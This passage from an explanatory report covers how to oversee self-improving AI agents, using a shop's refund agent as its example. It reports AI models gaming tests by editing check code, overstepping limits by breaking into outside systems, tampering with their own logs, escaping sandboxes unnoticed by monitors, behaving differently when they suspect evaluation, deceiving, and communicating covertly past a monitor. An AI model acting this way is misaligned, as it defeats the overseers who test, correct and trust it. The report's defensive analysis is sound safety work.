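*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often summaries, skills and other material derived from a stored item remain available to the agent after someone deletes or corrects the original, or after a tool changes. Six existing memory systems left between 70% and 94% of the affected material available.

Their own system first withdraws everything derived from the source, which cut this share to zero. That result follows from the design and holds only if the store has a complete record of which items were derived from which. Rebuilding the withdrawn material was much harder. After a deletion, the system produced valid replacements for 22% of the items it considered potentially repairable in one benchmark and 5% in the other. The shop could stop its agents from using the bad material but would lose much of the good information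 mixed in with it.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tried a more selective repair. Their program follows the links from a faulty note, keeps any derived note that has separate support, and reruns only the steps that affected the answer. It produced a correct answer in 85% of 150 simulated cases, compared with 77% when a language model decided what to repair. It also kept all the sound notes.

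But the failure came back in 27% of cases when the agent used the repaired store again, compared with 12% after the language model's broader repair. One likely reason is that the program keeps a derived note if even one of its sources is sound, although that source may support only part of the note. The method also only works once someone has identified the faulty notes, and it can't recover a payment.

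Both systems depend on records that many agents don't keep. The MemTX tests showed that an agent may not declare every source it used, so a program should save the list of notes in the prompt each time the agent writes a new note. The list will include notes that had no influence, which means more to check after an error, but it is safer than a list that leaves out the false note.

If the links are missing, the shop can restore an earlier version of the whole store. Cui and colleagues deliberately damaged a store and recovered all its active notes this way, without needing to identify the damaged entries. Restoring an earlier version also removes every good note written since, so the shop would need to put those notes through the gate again.

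There is still little evidence on full repair. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 papers, calls rollback the rarest capability and reports that most systems can't identify which decisions a bad record affected. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how reliably derived facts and summaries can be repaired as an open question. Chen and colleagues recommend that any claim of recovery state which derived items were repaired and tested, and which couldn't be reached.

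### Safety tests as the store grows

Checking notes one at a time can't reveal what they do together. Chen and colleagues point out that a new skill may look harmless on its own but complete a harmful procedure when combined with the agent's existing skills. The shop should therefore test the whole agent with its current notes. At 1,000 notes a day, a daily test would be sensible, plus one after every dreaming job.

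Each test should include the same harmful requests, such as a refund to a stolen card, and the same legitimate ones, to check for over-refusal. The shop should run each test several times on a copy of the note store, because the agent may write notes during testing that would change how it treats customers. The shop should also test the agent with an empty note store. If that version gets worse too, the notes aren't the only cause.

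Frequent testing matters because safety can collapse suddenly, as it did in Shao and colleagues' customer-service simulation. Even frequent tests will miss a dangerous note unless one of their requests causes the agent to retrieve it.

If the agent fails, the shop can stop adding new notes and return to the last version that passed. It can then find the cause by repeatedly splitting the day's notes in half and testing which half causes the failure. Finding one bad note among 1,000 would take about ten rounds, if that note causes the failure reliably and on its own.

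### What oversight costs

Requiring approval delays good notes as well as bad ones. If the agent writes the yen note on Friday evening and nobody approves it until Monday, every Japanese customer who asks for a refund over the weekend may get one per cent of the money. In the meantime, the agent could use the unapproved note to send yen refunds to a clerk, but not to decide how much to pay. Chen and colleagues propose such graded permissions, from notes that an agent may only read to notes that can authorise an action.

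Automatic checks are faster but still have drawbacks. With some models, MemTX used up to 14% more text than the other systems. In one version of the test, it required a previously approved note for tasks with outside effects. When the store started without any approved notes, MemTX completed up to four fewer of the 90 tasks. Once the store contained approved notes, the difference was no longer statistically detectable.

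Human attention is harder to plan for. A reviewer who approves 200 sound notes in a row may start approving them without reading, much as one NASA manager searched the lessons database mainly to meet a requirement. The shop could measure this by adding a few notes with known faults and counting how many the reviewer catches. It would have to keep the agents from using the faulty notes.

Strict rules about what an agent records can also reduce its performance. Two Claude models lost most of the benefit of their notes after Anthropic told them to record only failures. The shop should therefore let the agent record successes, failures and tentative ideas in its drafts, and apply the strict rules before a note influences a payment.

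## How to oversee changes to weights and code

Reading a change before it takes effect works for notes and, up to a point, for code, but not for weights. The shop therefore has to rely mainly on tests that the agent cannot alter. One lineage of the Darwin Gödel Machine got a perfect score by changing the code that a check depended on.

### A gate outside the agent's reach

Suppose the refund agent proposes several patches and training runs to fix its yen refunds. An update gate could take them through seven steps:

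1. Run each candidate on a copy of the shop's systems, with no connection to the internet or to real payments.
2. Score the current version and the candidates with the same tests and the same grading program, which the agent can't read or edit.
3. Retest the best candidate on held-out tasks, which nobody used to produce or choose it.
4. Run separate safety tests, and reject any candidate that fails them, however well it handles refunds.
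5. Have a person approve the change.
6. Release it to a small share of customers first.
7. Keep the old version ready for a rollback.

Isolating agents is harder than it sounds. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

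The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access on purpose, to make a hacking test realistic, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs as they happened and reconsidered how it designs tests. The shop should block outside connections in the network itself, since a sentence in the prompt can't block them, and check the block before every run.

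The fixed evaluator in the second step makes versions comparable. Gong and colleagues write the change in risk from one update as

Δr = r(new version; J, E) − r(old version; J, E)

Here r is the measured risk, such as the share of stolen-card refund requests that the agent pays. Both versions are tested with the same evaluator, J, and the same test environment, E. If the old version pays 4 of 200 such requests and the new one pays 10, Δr is 3 percentage points. With samples this small, the rise could be due to chance, so the shop should run more tests before it decides.

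The evaluator will have to change as the shop adds currencies and learns about new kinds of fraud. When the tests change, the shop can score the same versions of the agent with both the old and the new tests. Otherwise it can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better agent or easier tests. It should also run each new test on saved earlier versions. If the June version fails a new test for duplicate refunds, the May version may fail it too, which would mean the June update didn't cause the fault.

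Failing a safety test should rule out a candidate whatever its other scores, because a combined score would let it make up for paying more fraudsters by closing complaints faster. For weight changes, the tests also have to cover subjects far from refunds, since training on a narrow task can change how a model behaves on unrelated ones.

A person can check a code change more directly than a change to weights. A programmer can read the yen patch and try it with the Ugandan shilling. For a training run, the approver can examine the examples, the scoring rule and the test results, but not what the model learned. The approver should also see the results for rejected candidates, because a patch that passed after forty similar ones failed is more suspect than one that passed first time.

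A staged release can catch errors that the tests missed, but only if it lasts long enough. Suppose the new version handles 100 refunds a day and gets one in 500 wrong. The chance of seeing no wrong refunds is 82% on the first day and 6% over two weeks. Someone also has to check the payments independently, because the refund tool reported success when it paid out ¥50.

A rollback should cover everything the new version wrote. If the shop restores last week's weights but keeps this week's notes, the old model will start by reading the withdrawn version's lessons.

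### How luck picks a winner

Held-out tests matter most when the agent tries many changes. Suppose it produces 80 variants, none better than the original, and each has a 50% chance of solving any given task. The shop scores each variant on 60 tasks. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

The highest of 80 values drawn from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.43 standard deviations above the mean. The best variant will therefore score about

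0.50 + 2.43 × 0.065 ≈ 0.66

A manager who sees only this result will conclude that the agent has improved by 16 points, but it hasn't improved. On new tasks, the winner will average 50% again.

A longer selection test reduces the problem:

| Tasks in the selection test | Typical score of the best of 80 equal variants |
|---|---|
| 60 | 66% |
| 240 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 54% |

The calculation assumes that every task is a coin toss. In a real test, some tasks are easy for every variant and others are too hard for all of them, so luck affects scores less and the false gain is usually smaller, though it doesn't disappear.

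The held-out test must also be large. With 60 new tasks, the margin of error for one version is about 13 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 50% to 55%, the shop would need roughly 1,600 tasks for each version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

Held-out tasks also become less reliable with reuse. If the shop rejects a winner that fails them and then tests the next one on the same tasks, it has started to use them for selection. If each useless change has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The shop should therefore limit the number of attempts or draw new tasks for each one.

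### Small risks over many updates

A gate that rarely fails can still let something through if the agent uses it often enough. Suppose each accepted change independently has a 1% chance of making the agent less safe in a way that nobody notices. The chance of at least one such loss after 100 changes is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

At one change a week, the shop would reach this point after almost two years. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 attempts in about two weeks, so at that rate it could propose 100 changes in less than three weeks.

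| Chance of an unnoticed loss per change | After 10 changes | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A test that misses one-tenth as many losses allows about ten times as many changes at the same overall risk. A second test that catches half of the losses missed by the first would cut this risk after 100 changes from 63% to 39%.

Nobody has measured the 1%, and real losses may not be independent. If they all come from the same blind spot, such as having no tests with disputed refunds, the chance of at least one loss is lower, but several are likely to occur together. The expected number after 100 changes is one in either case.

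The shop should compare each candidate with the original agent as well as with its immediate predecessor. Suppose the gate allows the refusal rate to fall by half a point per update, since a difference that small could be chance. A hundred updates could then lower the rate from 95% to 45%, with each one passing the gate. Comparing candidates with the original agent would reveal the decline within a few updates.

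### Why tests are becoming weaker evidence

A safety test predicts what an agent will do in real use only if the agent behaves the same way during the test. AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening "faster than we anticipated".

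One problem is that models suspect they are being tested. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 summarizes AISI's findings in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). It reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

A model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently because of it. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked for a connection between the suspicion and the behavior by examining signals inside the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that a judge model linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model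 would otherwise have done, so outsiders can't tell how far to discount the results.

Two experiments measured the effect on behaviour, and their results at first seem to conflict. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, improving them if the description was right and worsening them if it was wrong.

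peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task with a tempting shortcut and added one line stating that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it took only a couple of days.

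The results are compatible if the agent's behavior depends on its guess about the test's purpose, because peralice's line also hinted at that purpose. An agent may continue despite a warning it would respect at work if it thinks the test measures persistence, and it may behave better than usual if it thinks the test measures honesty. A test can therefore make an agent look either more or less dangerous than it is.

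An update can lower the measured risk just by making the agent better at recognising the test. This is especially likely with a fixed set of tests, since the agent may meet the same questions at every update or find them in its training data. The shop needs some fixed tests for comparison, but it should also replay recent real refunds with a dummy payment tool, because an agent would find these replays harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

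Monitoring an agent at work could make up for weaker tests, but AISI found that this is becoming harder too. A monitor, often another model, reads the agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning, so it has less to read when the agent can solve problems without writing its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student up to about six minutes.

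AISI also had models try to escape simulated sandboxes (isolated test environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

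OpenAI has reported that some of its agents tried to tamper with their own logs. Any logs that a gate depends on should therefore be stored where the agent has no write access.

### What METR found in Anthropic's case for safety

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on more than tests. It argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or to be severely misaligned, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if either assumption were wrong. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

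In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. But they described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

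Every successful update makes a self-improving agent more capable. If people trust the agent mostly because it can't do much, each update weakens their reason to trust it, even if its behaviour in tests stays the same. The check for approving updates should therefore require stronger evidence of safety as the agent improves, rather than keep a fixed pass mark.

The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, but it did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Anthropic gave METR much wider access for its November assessment of research speed, and said its heavy redactions withheld information that could help other developers move faster. The motive is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to take more on trust.

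### A release that OpenAI stopped

Checks before release do sometimes stop a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the assigned task without checking back. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous one on two tests of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported its actions accurately.

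OpenAI compared the new version with the old one, as the gate's second step requires, and the safety results led it to stop a product it had expected to put into ChatGPT within weeks. So the tests still detected a serious problem in a leading model, despite AISI's findings about test awareness.

The case is weaker evidence about gates for self-improving agents. People trained this model and could take their time over the decision, whereas a self-improving agent might propose its next version the same day. OpenAI also wrote the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself. Finally, the public hears about models that fail, but would not have heard about one that passed only because it recognised the tests and behaved well.

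The decision also concerned release to customers, but an unreleased model can do harm inside the company that built it. Jain said that development should be safe there too, and Anthropic's risk report describes a review before a model's internal use. The shop could likewise put a new version through the gate before the agent uses it to write the next patch, even if no customer will ever use it.

### Thresholds for AI-driven research

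A gate checks one change at a time, so AI companies also need to know when the whole process has become fast enough to require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for this is a twofold acceleration, which METR thinks the July models may already have crossed.

How much AI speeds up research is much harder to measure than a refund. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the evidence. In summarizing a small staff survey, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

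Anthropic has since revised its threshold for automated research, as its August report records. A company that learns its measure was poor should change it. But a developer that both measures the acceleration and defines the limit is much like an agent that can edit its own evaluator. Outsiders could check such a revision more easily if the company reported the same models against both the old and new thresholds for a time, as the shop would do with a new set of tests.

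In principle, accumulated notes would count towards a threshold of this kind, because the threshold concerns how fast research moves, whatever the cause. If a research agent's notes let it finish experiments in half the time, they speed up research just as better weights would. In practice, no single note would trigger a review. The threshold doesn't apply to agents in ordinary businesses, such as the refund agent, however much they change.

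### Whether notes count as a change

Any rule that requires approval for a new version has to define "new version." If the definition covers only weights and code, the shop must get approval for the yen patch but can let the agent add "approve all refunds under $500" to its notes without approval. That would leave a large gap, since notes alone nearly halved one coding agent's refusals in Shao and colleagues' study.

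A definition based on behaviour would close the gap, but almost every note changes some behaviour, so people would have to approve them all.

A workable rule could state in advance which changes the agent may make, how the shop will test them and when the agent must stop. The approver would review this plan once. For the refund agent, the plan might allow notes recording facts about currencies and delivery times, but require separate approval for any note that alters a payment limit or removes a check. It could also require a full safety test after every 500 notes, and count the agent as a new version if its refusal rate falls clearly below the original, whether a note, a patch or a training run caused the fall.

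Such a plan works well for notes and small patches, since a reviewer can see whether they fall within the permitted range. It works less well for weights, because if the plan is to "improve yen refunds and change nothing else", no test can fully confirm that a training run left everything else unchanged.

### Ban it or permit it within limits?

One argument for banning unsupervised self-modification is that an agent can propose changes faster than people can examine them, and even a small risk per change adds up. Tests are the main safeguard for weights, but they are becoming less reliable as models become more capable. A bad update may also help produce the next one, so a mistake can spread through many versions before anyone sees its effects. A ban would keep a person involved at the one point where a mistake is still easy to stop.

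Changes to the update process itself are the clearest case for oversight. Gong and colleagues compare an agent that stores one unsafe repair with an agent that rewrites its procedure for accepting changes so that it skips security checks. The unsafe repair affects the tasks that use it, but the rewritten procedure can let through any number of further changes. Tests designed for the old procedure may also not cover what the new one produces.

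Supporters of limited self-modification can point out that human approval doesn't guarantee safety. People chose the data in the experiments that produced emergent misalignment, and a tired reviewer may approve a bad patch that an automatic test would have rejected. Approval also delays good patches, just as it delays good notes. Banning changes to weights and code wouldn't remove the danger, because agents can learn harmful habits without such changes. Gong and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents with fixed weights learned through repeated feedback to communicate covertly, and leaked confidential information even though a monitor read their messages.

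The objections to a ban apply mostly to small, readable changes to code, so the two positions are closer than they look. An agent could reasonably repair its own currency conversion overnight if the patch can't change the payment limit, passes tests that the agent can't edit, and expires unless a programmer confirms it within a few days. The shop should also cap the number of such patches to limit how far small risks can add up.

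The case for letting a deployed agent update its own weights without approval is much weaker. Such changes are the hardest to inspect and undo, and the shop gains little from the speed, because a note or a patch can correct the refunds while the training run waits for review. The agent should not be allowed to change the gate, its tests or its logs. It may report that a test is wrong, as the yen test would be if it expected ¥50, but a person should correct it.
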